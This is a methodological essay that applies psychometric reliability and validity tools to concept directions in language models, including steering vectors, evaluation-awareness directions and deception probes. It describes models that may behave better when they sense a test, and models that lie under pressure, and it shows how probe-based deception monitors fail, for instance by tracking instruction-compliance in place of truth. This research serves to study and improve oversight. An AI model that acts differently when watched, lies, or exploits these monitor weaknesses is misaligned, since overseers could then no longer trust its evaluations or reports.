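Suppose an activation with n coordinates is an exact sum of M uncorrelated features, with M larger than n, and a researcher uses the best linear estimate of each feature. The average of ρ² over all the features is then n/M, whatever their directions and variances, as long as the activations vary in every dimension. With 16 features per coordinate, the average is about 0.06, and two equally valid versions of a feature with this value could have a correlation as low as −0.88. Widening the network doesn't raise the average if the number of features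 grows in proportion.

High variance and sparsity can each reduce or remove this indeterminacy. A feature with much more variance than the others can have a ρ near one, and a researcher who collects only simple true and false statements may well make truth such a feature. If few features are active at once and the dictionary meets the spark condition, an activation has only one sparse description, so the features are determined even though no linear reading recovers them all. Sparsity then has the same effect as a large number of tests in Peeters's theorem.

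A projection on a chosen direction has no factor indeterminacy, since we can calculate it exactly from the activation, but what it measures remains uncertain. *Latent variable theory* (2008) defines a variable as observed if we can infer it from the data with certainty, and as latent otherwise. By this definition the projection is observed, but whether the model treats a statement as true is latent.

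Guttman's formula applies to this inference too. If a projection correlates with truth at 0.9, it can also correlate at 0.9 with another property, such as plausibility, that correlates with truth at only 2 × 0.81 − 1 = 0.62. The projection would then measure plausibility as well as it measures truth. As with truth and belief, researchers can separate the two by testing the projection on statements where they differ. Psychologists can't do this for g because they can't measure g separately from the tests.

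### What ablation and steering add

Interpretability researchers can also intervene, which psychologists mostly can't. *Intervention and Identifiability in Latent Variable Modelling* studies intervention as a way to choose between hypotheses that fit the data equally well.

Besides steering, researchers can use ablation, which removes whatever lies along a direction v. For a v of length one, this means replacing h with

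h − (v · h)v.

Some researchers ablate a direction v by setting v · h to its average value rather than to zero, because an activation h with no component along v may be unlike those that normally occur in the model. Roughly, ablation tests whether the component along v is necessary for the model's output, and steering tests whether increasing it is enough to change the output.

Ablation and steering can give different results. Suppose a model answers "true" whenever at least one of two coordinates is high, and both are high for true statements. Ablating one coordinate changes nothing, because the other still triggers the answer, but raising one is enough to make the model answer "true" to a false statement. If the model instead answers "true" only when both coordinates are high, ablating either one stops it from answering "true", while raising only one for a false statement has no effect.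 So neither a failed ablation nor a failed steering test shows that the model doesn't use a direction.

Both tests also need a comparison with random directions of the same length, since any large enough disturbance will change what a model writes. If a direction passes this comparison and also changes the behaviour in the way its name predicts, that is good evidence that it has a causal role. The steering results for the Assistant Axis partly meet this standard.

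However, a successful intervention doesn't determine the axes. In the four-test example, raising the general factor by one is the same as raising verbal and numerical ability by 0.71 each. If someone could make this change, its effects would exactly match what the loadings predict under either description, so the result wouldn't favor one over the other.

### Vectors that the output ignores

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, make a stronger claim. They argue that the output can't single out a steering vector even when the axes are fixed. Their paper, first posted in February 2026, starts from the logits, which are the scores that a model gives to each possible next token. For small changes, adding αv to an activation changes the logits by about

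αJv,

where J is the Jacobian, the matrix of rates at which each logit changes with each coordinate. If v₀ is a vector for which Jv₀ = 0, then J(v + v₀) = Jv, so v and v + v₀ have the same effect. For example, if the output depends on only the first two of three coordinates, the vectors (1, 0, 0) and (1, 0, 3) steer the model identically. Any multiple of v₀ will do, so there are infinitely many equivalent vectors.

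Venkatesh and Kurapath's algebra is right, but it requires that some v₀ exists, which their stated assumptions don't guarantee. A model may have 50,000 logits and 4,000 coordinates, so J could easily map every direction to at least a small change in the logits. The same v₀ must also work for every prompt. If one prompt's output is unaffected only by changes to the second coordinate, and another's only by changes to the third, no direction leaves both outputs unchanged. Venkatesh and Kurapath argue that collecting more prompts doesn't help because all prompts probe much the same few dimensions, but that is an empirical claim about the network. Even a vector that leaves the next token's logits unchanged may affect later tokens, whose computation uses the altered activations.

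They also point out that transforming the activations invertibly, and adjusting the later weights to match, would change the steering vector but not the outputs. But this only describes the same intervention in different coordinates. It doesn't show that two different vectors can have the same effect in a fixed network.

### What the experiments tested

Venkatesh and Kurapath took difference-of-means vectors for five traits (formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness) in Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.1-8B. To each vector v they added a random vector at right angles to it, then compared the texts the model wrote when steered with v and with the sum. The average trait scores mostly differed by less than 0.2 standard deviations, but by nearly 0.7 in one setting. They conclude that very different vectors can steer equally well.

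How much the two steering vectors differed depends on the lengths of v and the vector added to it. The added vector had length 1, but the paper doesn't give the length of v. If v also had length 1, the steering vectors were 45 degrees apart. If v had length 5, they were 11 degrees apart, and if it had length 10, only 6. It would be surprising if vectors 6 degrees apart hadn't worked equally well. In an earlier version of the paper, with three traits, the added vector was chosen so that the sum was about as long as v. This is possible only if the added vector is short compared with v. Even if the sum is 5% longer than v, the added vector is less than a third as long as v.

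The difference between two steered texts would also be small if neither vector had changed the trait. Ruling this out requires comparing v with no steering, which the effect sizes don't do. The earlier version did vary the steering strength from 0 to 2 for formality, and the scores for the two vectors stayed within 0.023 of each other on a scale from 0 to 1. But this doesn't show that either vector changed formality, because the scores would be just as close if both stayed flat as the strength increased.

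The same problem affects the most striking result, in which two vectors received similar scores despite having a cosine similarity of −0.54. Both vectors may steer well, because two vectors that each have a cosine of 0.48 with the direction that changes the trait can have a cosine of −0.54 with each other, by the same geometry as Guttman's formula. Alternatively, neither may have had much effect.

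In the paper's own measurements, a perpendicular vector of the same length as v moved the logits between 54% and 105% as far as v did, so the added vectors do affect the output. Venkatesh and Kurapath plausibly explain that these changes are spread over the vocabulary without pushing the trait in a consistent direction. If so, the added vector changes the model's behaviour in ways the trait score doesn't measure.

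We would expect this even if J had no invisible directions. For small changes, an average trait score responds to only one direction in activation space, and moving along the other 4,095 dimensions in Llama leaves it unchanged. A random unit vector typically has a component of only about 1/64 along the direction that affects the score. Venkatesh and Kurapath are therefore right that a single score can't identify a steering vector, but the reason is simpler than the one they give.

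Their estimate of how many dimensions don't affect the output is weaker still. They report 57 effective dimensions out of 4,096 for Llama and 139 out of 2,048 for Qwen, and assume the rest have no effect. These figures come from the activations on 200 prompts, not from the Jacobian. If each prompt contributes one activation, the number of effective dimensions can't exceed 200 for any network. Shifting activations along a direction in which they hardly vary may also have a strong effect on the output.

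A better test would compute J for many prompts and look for directions that have almost no effect under any of them. The researcher would first check that adding v changes the trait, then add a vector in one of these directions at several times the length of v. If the full distribution of outputs stayed the same, that would be good evidence for the strong claim.

### A causal role without a unique direction

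Venkatesh and Kurapath list assumptions that could make a steering vector unique: independent non-Gaussian traits, sparse vectors, a relation that stays stable across environments, or consistency between layers. They didn't test whether imposing any of these recovers a unique vector. The earlier version repeated the comparison on new topics, new genres and safety-related prompts. The differences averaged 0.35 standard deviations and ranged from 0.21 to 0.63, so the equivalence was only approximate.

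One could also choose the shortest of the equivalent vectors, which has no component that leaves the output unchanged. There is exactly one for a given J and measure of length, but choosing it is a convention, and the choice changes with the prompt if J does. A researcher who can see the activations could instead require v to match how they change when the trait changes. A difference of means does this, but the sum of that difference and an arbitrary v₀ generally doesn't. Venkatesh and Kurapath count two vectors as equivalent if the outputs agree, even when the researcher can see the activations, so their definition leaves this evidence out.

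Someone who only wants more formal text can use any of the equivalent vectors, but the choice matters a great deal if they also want to read the trait from the activations. In the three-coordinate example, (1, 0, 0) and (1, 0, 3) steer identically, but they give the readings h₁ and h₁ + 3h₃. If h₁ and h₃ are uncorrelated and have equal variance, the correlation between the two readings is only 0.32. A vector that reliably makes a model more honest could therefore be a poor monitor for dishonesty.

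## Whether the same direction returns under other prompts, languages and models

A direction is a poor monitor if another researcher, using the same method on different sentences, would find a different direction. Psychologists treat this as a question of reliability, which is how consistent a measurement stays when incidental conditions change. Activations can be measured with almost no error, but the direction can still change with the text researchers choose.

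### Split halves

People remember questions, so giving them the same test twice is a poor check. Psychologists often divide the questions into two halves instead, score each half separately and correlate the two scores. A half is less reliable than the whole test because it is shorter. Charles Spearman and William Brown each published a correction for this in 1910:

r_full = 2r / (1 + r).

If the two halves of a test correlate at 0.6, the whole test has a reliability of 1.2/1.6 = 0.75. A test n times as long as one half has a reliability of nr / (1 + (n − 1)r), where r is the correlation between the halves.

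The same method works for a difference of means. The researcher computes one direction from each half of the data and takes the cosine between them, r. Suppose the true difference has squared length S, and sampling error in each half adds a squared length N in an unrelated direction. Then r is about S/(S + N). Using all the data halves N, so two directions each computed from a sample of the full size would have a cosine of about S/(S + N/2), which equals 2r/(1 + r).

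Said, Oguntade and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility*, did this for sentiment in English, Hausa and Yoruba. Native speakers wrote 100 pairs of messages in each language, one pleased and one annoyed, on 25 topics. The researchers used ten topics to choose a layer, then repeatedly split the pairs from the other fifteen into halves, keeping pairs on the same topic together. They also trained a probe at that layer. The table gives the ranges across four models.

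| Language | Cosine between halves | Probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.74 to 0.87 | 97% to 100% |
| Hausa | 0.59 to 0.76 | 77% to 87% |
| Yoruba | 0.10 to 0.40 | 63% to 74% |

The Yoruba probes do better than chance even though their directions barely repeat, so a probe's accuracy doesn't show whether another sample would give the same direction. In the worst case, the cosine was 0.10 with about 30 pairs per half, and the formula implies that reaching 0.80 would take more than 1,000 pairs per half. This estimate is rough because the 95% interval for that cosine runs from −0.10 to 0.30. The directions may repeat less in Yoruba because its words break into more tokens than English words, or because Yoruba is probably rarer in the training data, but three languages are too few to tell which matters.

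Said and colleagues found that differences of means were more reproducible than probe weights in all 23 combinations of model, language and method they could compare. For English in the smallest Gemma model, the cosine was 0.86 for differences of means and 0.52 for probe weights. In the retraining experiments on chain-of-thought probes, the patterns were also more stable than the weights.

High agreement can also be misleading. When Said and colleagues averaged activations over all the tokens of Yoruba messages in the AfroLlama model, the halves agreed at 0.94 at one layer. But the resulting direction was nearly identical to the one separating long messages from short ones (cosine 0.997), so it reliably measured message length.

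### Dividing the variance among several conditions

Split halves vary only the statements, but the prompt, language and layer can change too. In a 1972 book, Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out generalizability theory, which handles several such conditions at once. They call each kind of condition a facet, and divide the variance of the scores among the object being measured, the facets, and the interactions between them.

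Here is an invented example with three models and two prompts.

| Model | Score with prompt 1 | Score with prompt 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 72 |
| B | 78 | 78 |
| C | 72 | 96 |

Prompt 2 gives higher scores on average, and it also changes the order, since B leads with prompt 1 and C with prompt 2. The standard calculation gives a variance of 48 for the model, 48 for the prompt and 72 for the interaction between them. The prompt's own variance doesn't affect a ranking, because it raises or lowers every model equally. For ranking models by their average over k prompts, the generalizability coefficient is therefore

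Eρ² = σ²_model / (σ²_model + σ²_interaction / k).

The coefficient is 48/(48 + 72) = 0.40 with one prompt and 48/(48 + 12) = 0.80 with six, and 0.80 is a common standard for acceptable reliability. If a model's absolute score matters, and not just its rank, the prompt's variance also counts as error, which lowers the coefficient for one prompt to 48/168, or 0.29.

### The sense of being tested

If a model recognises a test and behaves better because of it, safety evaluations will be misleading. Several groups have therefore looked for an "evaluation awareness" direction by taking the difference between the model's mean activations on prompts that announce an evaluation and on prompts that describe ordinary use. They score a model by how well this direction separates other prompts of the two kinds. In 2025 Chaudhary and colleagues reported that larger models score higher. A 2026 study by Manek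 found the opposite trend.

Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, tested how much the wording matters. He wrote six paragraphs announcing an evaluation and six describing ordinary deployment, and placed each in front of the same tasks. Pairing each evaluation paragraph with each deployment paragraph gave 36 directions per model. He scored each direction in each model by how far its AUROC on 400 other prompts was from 0.5, using the layer where that distance was largest.

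The main analysis uses four sizes of Qwen2.5. The next table shows scores for three pairs that share an evaluation framing, which tells the model that supervisors are watching a trial, and differ only in their deployment framing.

| Deployment framing | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | Correlation with log of size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An agent partway through a job | 0.170 | 0.176 | 0.189 | 0.217 | +0.94 |
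| A service answering an app's requests | 0.158 | 0.170 | 0.247 | 0.130 | −0.02 |
| A private everyday chat | 0.242 | 0.187 | 0.186 | 0.188 | −0.82 |

Of the 36 pairs, 21 gave a positive correlation between evaluation awareness and model size, and 15 gave a negative one. A researcher could therefore report that evaluation awareness grows with size, shrinks with size or is unrelated to it.

Correlations across four points are unstable, so these signs could be noise. To check, Noël recomputed each pair's trend on separate halves of the 400 prompts. The two sets of trends correlated at 0.78, or 0.87 after the Spearman–Brown correction, so a framing pair gives repeatable scores for these four models. This repeatability isn't evidence that model size has a real effect under any of the framings, because four models can differ for many other reasons.

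The directions also depend on the framing. Two directions from the same pair of framings but different tasks had a cosine of 0.9995, while directions from different pairs averaged 0.37. The task text is identical on both sides of the subtraction and largely cancels, so high agreement across tasks is expected, and a single task recovers the direction with a cosine of 0.99. In Manek's data, where the sentences vary more, a single example gave a cosine of only 0.14, and directions from separate halves of the data had a cosine of 0.93.

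If anything, the figure of 0.37 overstates the agreement, since it includes pairs that have one framing in common. Noël attributes 27% of the variance in the directions to a part that all the pairs share, 40% to the evaluation framing and 32% to the deployment framing, so two pairs with no framing in common should agree at only about 0.27. Averaging all 36 directions would cut the variance of the framing-specific parts to a sixth, and two such averages with no framings in common should agree at about 0.70. There does seem to be a common direction, but a single pair of prompts gives a poor estimate of it.

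### Why more prompts help and more test items do not

For the scores, the model accounted for only 0.8% of the variance. With k framing pairs and n blocks of test items, the generalizability coefficient is

Eρ² = σ²_m / (σ²_m + σ²_mw/k + σ²_mi/n + σ²_res/(kn)),

where m stands for the model, w for the wording, i for the items and res for what remains. The coefficient was 0.018 for one framing pair and one block. Adding items without limit would raise it only to 0.021, because the interaction between model and wording, which is roughly 46 times the variance between models, is divided by k and not by n. Adding framing pairs without limit would raise it to 0.541.

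It stops there because Noël's design has only four blocks of items, so the interaction between model and items remains. More items therefore help only once there are many prompts. On these figures, reaching 0.80 would take the extra prompts and more than three times as many items. Noël's more optimistic estimate of nine framing pairs assumes that the models differ as much as their published scores suggest. Treating the two sides of the contrast separately gives a requirement of 56 evaluation framings.

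The 0.8% figure could change with the models tested, because reliability depends on how much they differ from one another. Four models from one family may have similar levels of evaluation awareness. Noël repeated the analysis on two other families and recomputed the Qwen2.5 coefficient so that the three coefficients are comparable.

| | Qwen2.5 | Qwen3 | OLMo-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of model sizes | 4 | 6 | 4 |
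| Model's share of the variance | 0.8% | 3.2% | 13.1% |
| Coefficient, one framing pair | 0.012 | 0.067 | 0.263 |
| Framing pairs with a positive trend | 58% | 67% | 83% |

In all three families the interaction between model and wording is larger than the variance between models, and some framings reverse the trend. But in OLMo-2 the score rises with size in five of six framing pairs, so the wording matters much less there.

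Noël also wrote all the framings, and a more uniform set would have produced less variation. He replies that the correlations published by Chaudhary and colleagues and by Manek both fall within the range his framings gave. That is weak support, because the range runs from −0.99 to +0.94 and would include almost any correlation. A better test would use framings written independently by several groups.

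Other choices mattered at least as much as the wording. Noël wrote 12 versions of the scoring procedure that all fit the published description but differed in details such as which layers and tokens they included. The choice of version accounted for 27.5% of the variance, more than any other component. A change in how a file encoded its line breaks once reversed the sign of one of his main results.

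Noël also built directions from shuffled labels, which should carry no information about evaluation. These reached between 70% and 116% of the scores Manek published. The 400 prompts are easy to separate by style, since a classifier that only counts words scores an AUROC of 0.993. The trend Chaudhary and colleagues reported held up better. Their correlation with model size fell only from 0.60 to 0.56 after allowing for the search over layers, though Noël couldn't run the shuffled-label check on their models.

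### Congruence, and how rotation can create it

Psychologists compare factors from two studies with Tucker's congruence coefficient. If x and y are the loadings of the same tests on the two factors, it is

φ = Σxᵢyᵢ / √(Σxᵢ² Σyᵢ²),

which is the cosine between the two loading vectors. Lovik, Nassiri and colleagues (2020), in *A Modified Tucker's Congruence Coefficient for Factor Matching*, recount that Cyril Burt proposed it in 1948 and Ledyard Tucker made it popular. Proposed cutoffs for calling two factors the same range from 0.80 to 0.95, and most are rules of thumb.

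The congruence coefficient is inflated when most loadings have the same sign. For example, loadings of (0.8, 0.8, 0.4, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.4, 0.8, 0.8) have a congruence of 0.80, although the tests that load most on one factor load least on the other and the two lists correlate at −1. The same factor can also have a low coefficient by chance. Lovik and colleagues drew 1,000 subsamples of 4,460 people from one personality survey, and the factors they matched correctly had coefficients as low as 0.47.

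These cutoffs don't transfer to activations. Random directions in 4,096 dimensions have a cosine near zero, so a cosine of 0.37 is far above chance, but the two directions are still far from the same. It is more useful to compare a cosine with those between unrelated directions in the same activations and those between repeated estimates of the same direction.

A more serious problem is that rotating one solution to match another before comparing them, called target or Procrustes rotation, can make unrelated factors look alike. John Nesselroade and Paul Baltes showed this in a classic 1970 paper by matching factors from random data.

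Rotation can make factors agree even when they are all noise. Suppose a study of 10 tests keeps five noise factors. Their loadings span a random five-dimensional subspace of a ten-dimensional space. For any chosen target, the closest vector in that subspace has an average squared cosine of 5/10 with the target, so rotation can produce a factor with a congruence of about 0.7. If two such studies keep six factors each, their subspaces must share at least 6 + 6 − 10 = 2 dimensions. Rotating both solutions can then produce two factors that match perfectly across the studies, even though the data are noise.

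Researchers face the same risk when they compare directions between models. One model's coordinates don't correspond to another's, so researchers can fit a linear map from one model's activations to the other's. But if both models have 4,096 coordinates, some map will usually send any 4,096 activations exactly onto any other 4,096. Agreement therefore counts as evidence only on inputs that weren't used to fit the map, and the evidence is stronger if the agreement disappears when the map is fitted to mismatched inputs. Lu and colleagues avoided the problem in their work on the Assistant Axis by comparing where the same roles fell on each model's axis.

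### The same measure in another language

Even if a factor reappears in another group, scores from the two groups may not be comparable. Psychologists call the required property measurement invariance. For group g, write the factor model with an intercept, the score expected from someone who is at zero on every factor:

x = ν_g + Λ_g ξ + ε.

Configural invariance means that the same tests load on the same factors in every group. Metric invariance means the loadings Λ_g are also equal, and scalar invariance means the intercepts ν_g are equal too. If a translated vocabulary test uses harder words, its intercept is lower, and people with the same verbal ability will score worse on it. Comparing group averages therefore requires scalar invariance. Lin (2026) argues in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* that researchers may need to establish invariance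 before they interpret differences between models, model versions or sets of prompts.

Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026) provide data relevant to all three levels in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, although they don't use these terms. They extracted an Assistant Axis from Qwen3-32B in English and 30 other languages, using translations of 30 roles and 50 questions. They computed the axis as a difference of means, using only fully played roles.

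Something like configural invariance seems to hold across languages. Yoo and colleagues broke each language's axis down into directions that make the model more likely to say particular words, and in 26 languages the first word selected was "recommendations" or "policies". But the axes themselves differ, as if the loadings had changed. Their cosine with the English axis ranged from 0.378 for Swahili to 0.911 for Spanish and averaged 0.743. It was generally higher for languages with more text on the web, though Chinese was an exception at 0.621.

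Noise explains little of the Swahili result. Two English runs agreed at 0.969 and two Swahili runs at 0.886. If the two languages had the same true axis, and the errors were independent, the expected cosine between them would be

√(0.969 × 0.886) = 0.93.

The measured value of 0.378 is far lower. Yoo and colleagues did not report repeat runs for the other languages, so it is harder to say whether the Spanish axis really differs from the English one.

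The intercepts differ as well. In English, the model's ordinary state was above the minimum Lu and colleagues set for activation capping, but it was below that minimum in all 30 other languages. A monitor calibrated in English would therefore flag normal behaviour in Swahili as drift away from the assistant.

Translation may account for some of these differences. A language model translated all the prompts, and no native speakers checked the translations. Running the same translations again can't show how much a better translation would change the axis. Said and colleagues found that the source of the text can matter within a single language. The median cosine between directions from native messages and directions from human translations of the English messages was only 0.34.

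Some of those low cosines are noise. For Yoruba in the smallest Gemma model, the native and human-translated directions had a cosine of 0.06, but both were so unreliable that even identical true directions would be expected to give only 0.08. In AfroLlama, the native and machine-translated Yoruba directions had a cosine of 0.16, where identical true directions would be expected to give about 0.57, which suggests a real difference. Both cosines are low, so the noise baseline is needed to tell the two cases apart. Translation may be less of a problem for Yoo and colleagues, because they took activations from the model's own responses and not from the translated text.

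### A minimum reliability report

The evidence a direction needs depends on its use. A monitor for one product with a fixed prompt has to work under fewer conditions than a measure for comparing models. But accuracy on new statements is not enough for either, and a paper that presents a concept direction should also report:

1. The cosine between directions from separate halves of the data, with no topic in both halves, and the number of examples in each half.
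2. The cosines between directions from several independently written prompts, with both sides of the contrast varied, and the score for every prompt. Nine or ten prompt pairs is a reasonable start for ranking models, though Noël's results suggest that some comparisons need many more.
3. For comparisons between languages, a repeat run in each language and the cosine to expect if only noise separated them. For comparisons between models, results on inputs that played no part in aligning them.
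4. The score of directions built from shuffled labels, after the same search for the best layer, and the cosine with simple alternatives such as text length.
5. The rule for choosing the layer, the tokens included in each average, the exact prompts and the code.

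## Whether an honesty direction measures honesty

A direction found in every sample can still measure the wrong thing. One such direction was thought to track sentiment but turned out to track message length. A supposed honesty direction could track at least three things: whether a statement is true, whether the model believes it, and whether the model means to mislead.

| Case | True | Believed | Meant to mislead |
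|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | Yes | Yes | No |
| Honest mistake | No | Yes | No |
| False line written for a character in a story | No | No | No |
| Ordinary lie | No | No | Yes |
| Lie that happens to be true | Yes | No | Yes |
| True but misleading reply | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Researchers focus on different forms of dishonesty. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, count a statement as a lie if it contradicts the model's belief and the model intends someone to accept it. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, are more concerned with strategic deception, in which a system tries to give someone a false belief to achieve something. Strategic deception includes true but misleading replies, which aren't lies.

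More accurate models can be less honest. Ren and colleagues asked models about facts, first neutrally and then in situations that rewarded a false answer, and counted conflicting answers as lies. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (a correlation of 0.87) but less honest (−0.60).

### Construct validity and the multitrait-multimethod matrix

Construct validity is the degree to which evidence supports reading a score as a measure of the named concept. Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl introduced the idea in 1955. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (Freiesleben, 2026) explains their approach. Researchers write down how the concept should relate to other concepts and to things they can observe, then check whether the scores match those expected relationships. A measure of honesty, for example,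 should fall when a model has a reason to lie, and shouldn't rise just because the model learns more facts.

In 1959 Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske turned this into a table, the multitrait-multimethod matrix. The researcher measures several traits, each by several methods, and correlates all the measurements with one another. The example below is invented and uses 200 fine-tuned versions of one model. The diagonal shows the reliability of each measure, and bold marks the correlations between different methods of measuring the same trait.

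| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Honesty, probe | 0.90 | | | | | | | | |
| 2. Accuracy, probe | 0.40 | 0.90 | | | | | | | |
| 3. Politeness, probe | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.90 | | | | | | |
| 4. Honesty, self-report | **0.42** | 0.13 | 0.04 | 0.80 | | | | | |
| 5. Accuracy, self-report | 0.13 | **0.42** | 0.00 | 0.36 | 0.80 | | | | |
| 6. Politeness, self-report | 0.04 | 0.00 | **0.42** | 0.29 | 0.25 | 0.80 | | | |
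| 7. Honesty, behaviour | **0.56** | 0.17 | 0.06 | **0.48** | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.85 | | |
| 8. Accuracy, behaviour | 0.17 | **0.56** | 0.00 | 0.14 | **0.48** | 0.00 | 0.28 | 0.85 | |
| 9. Politeness, behaviour | 0.06 | 0.00 | **0.56** | 0.05 | 0.00 | **0.48** | 0.15 | 0.09 | 0.85 |

*Occupational Safety within Non-Routine Manufacturing Processes* (2025), which applies the matrix to ergonomics, lists Campbell and Fiske's rules for reading it. The reliabilities should be the highest numbers. The correlations between different measures of the same trait, shown in bold, should be clearly above zero, which is convergent evidence. They should also exceed the correlations between different traits, even traits measured by the same method, which is discriminant evidence. The honesty probe passes because it correlates at 0.56 with honest behaviour, but only 0.17 with accurate behaviour and 0.40 with the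 accuracy probe.

The next table shows the honesty probe's correlations if the honesty reading were wrong.

| Honesty probe correlated with | It measures honesty | It measures accuracy | It reflects only the probing method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest behaviour | 0.56 | 0.17 | 0.00 |
| Self-reported honesty | 0.42 | 0.13 | 0.00 |
| Accurate behaviour | 0.17 | 0.56 | 0.00 |
| Accuracy probe | 0.40 | 0.74 | 0.40 |
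| Politeness probe | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.40 |

A researcher who compared only the honesty and accuracy probes would get 0.40 both when the honesty probe works and when it measures only the method. The researcher needs the other methods to tell the two cases apart, and those methods must differ substantially from one another. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) includes a matrix of this kind, but it compares one questionnaire with another, so a habit of answering questionnaires in a certain way could raise all the correlations.

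*Don't Ask* (Martorell and Bianchi, 2026) compared models' ratings of their own wellbeing, interest, focus and impulsivity with probes for the same four states. A rating was most strongly associated with the probe for the same state in only 9 of 32 cases. Ratings of different states correlated at 0.23 on average, although the probe scores did not correlate positively, which suggests that the rating method itself affects every rating. Asking for a rating also shifted the probe scores by about three standard deviations, as did a neutral question about the length of the last reply. A researcher should therefore read the honesty probe before asking the model whether it was honest.

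### Equally accurate probes can measure different things

High accuracy doesn't rule out contamination by a second property. *Decodability Is Not Validity* (Klein, 2026) gives a simple proof. Let T be 1 if the target concept is present and 0 if not, and let N be the same for an unwanted "nuisance" property. The proof compares the scores T and T + αN, where α is between 0 and 1. Suppose T is honesty, N is following the user's instructions, and α is 0.8.

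| Response | T | T + 0.8N |
|---|---|---|
| Honest, follows instructions | 1 | 1.8 |
| Honest, breaks instructions | 1 | 1.0 |
| Dishonest, follows instructions | 0 | 0.8 |
| Dishonest, breaks instructions | 0 | 0.0 |

Both scores rank every honest response above every dishonest one, so both have an AUROC of 1. But the second score changes by 0.8 when only instruction-following changes.

Klein then measured this in Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. In one setting, he trained probes to detect whether a biography described a surgeon or a nurse, with gender as the nuisance variable. Profession and gender went together in 90% of the training data. He edited only the gender in new biographies and measured how far the probe's score moved, as a share of the gap between surgeons' and nurses' scores. Among Qwen probes with statistically equivalent accuracy, the shift ranged from 0.09 to 0.42 of that gap.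 In restaurant reviews, rewriting only the comments about food moved a "service" score by 0.54 to 0.83 of the corresponding gap.

Most of this effect came from the training data. First-person writing is unrelated to negativity in ordinary product reviews, but probes became sensitive to it when Klein correlated the two in training. When he removed the correlation, the average shift mostly disappeared for biographies and product reviews. Some of it remained for restaurant reviews, and individual scores still moved in both directions.

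A researcher can also choose a better probe without edited texts, by testing candidates on examples where the target and the nuisance disagree. For biographies in Qwen, this cut the average shift from 0.22 to 0.13 and lowered AUROC by only 0.001. But the researcher has to identify the nuisance first, and Klein regards passing such a test as necessary but not enough to establish construct validity.

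### From honesty vectors to deception probes

The best-known honesty vector comes from *Representation Engineering* (2023). The researchers placed true statements after an instruction to be honest or dishonest, and extracted a direction from the differences in activations. This direction could be used to identify which instruction the model had received with over 90% accuracy. It also responded to some lies the model told without instruction, to hallucinations, and to phrases in which a model only discussed how a lie would look. The last two responses are evidence against the direction measuring honesty, since a model can hallucinate or discuss lying without being dishonest.

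In 2025 Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained a classifier on nearly the same data and reported that it caught at least 96% of deceptive responses with a 1% false alarm rate. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) found an error in how the released code set the threshold. Correcting it reduced the share caught to 73.2%.

The training examples for this kind of probe need not contain any lies. The model's "reply" is the same true fact in both conditions, cut off before the end, and only the instruction differs. In the terms of the matrix, the instruction is the method. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B and found that the choice of instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in how well they worked. The default instructions gave an average AUROC of 0.689 on ten sets of deceptive responses. On one set, in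 which models lie under pressure about facts they know, the score was 0.374, worse than chance. Instructions about dishonesty under pressure raised it to 0.697, but this was the best result among many probes tried on that set, so it is probably an overestimate.

Testing a probe on new topics doesn't show that it measures honesty if the instructions stay the same. In *Rift* (2026), a probe trained on lies about geography scored a perfect 1.000 on lies about science and history. But the prompt wording was the same for all three topics, and *Rift* warns that the probe may have learned that wording.

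### Setting truth against compliance

*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* comes closest to filling in the discriminant cells for real probes. It uses 15 personas whose beliefs contradict the facts, such as a flat-earther and a medieval physician. In the first test, each model gives false answers in persona and true answers as an ordinary assistant, so a probe could succeed just by detecting the persona prompt. The second test puts the true and false answers after the same persona prompt.

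Three more tests pit truth against something else a probe might be detecting. In one, false answers are more probable than true ones. In another, the persona privately holds a false belief. In the compliance test, the model might be told to add 7 and 6 and put the answer in square brackets, but the correct answer appears in round brackets and a wrong one in square brackets. The table gives AUROCs for some of the probes in Llama 3.3 70B.

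| Probe | Different prompts | Same prompt | Probability | Persona belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty vector from *Representation Engineering* | 0.921 | 0.824 | 0.588 | 1.000 | 0.069 |
| Goldowsky-Dill, honesty instructions | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Follow-up question "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| True and false statements in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
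| New probe | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The older probes may still respond to truth despite their low compliance scores. In this test, every true answer breaks the instruction and every false one follows it. Under Klein's formula, true answers score 1 and false answers score α, so the ranking reverses when α exceeds 1. A compliance score near zero therefore means that compliance affects the probe's output more than truth does. A monitor using such a probe would rate a model as honest when it obeys an instruction to lie.

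The new probe was trained on simple facts and on questions where the prompt called for the wrong answer, so the training was designed to produce its perfect compliance score. Its score of 0.976 on the persona answers is better evidence, because the training data included no personas. Other nuisances probably remain. In Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe was nearly perfect on all three nuisance tests but scored 0.171 when both persona answers followed the same prompt.

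### Did the model really lie?

All of these scores depend on the labels, and labelling a response as a lie requires knowing what the model believed. Smith and colleagues describe three ways the labels can be wrong. A model may give a false answer as a trained reflex, without intending to deceive anyone. It may treat the prompt as a story and write what the character would say. The prompt may also change what the model believes. When the researchers told Google's Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, it was very hard to convince otherwise, so its false claims about itself may have been sincere.

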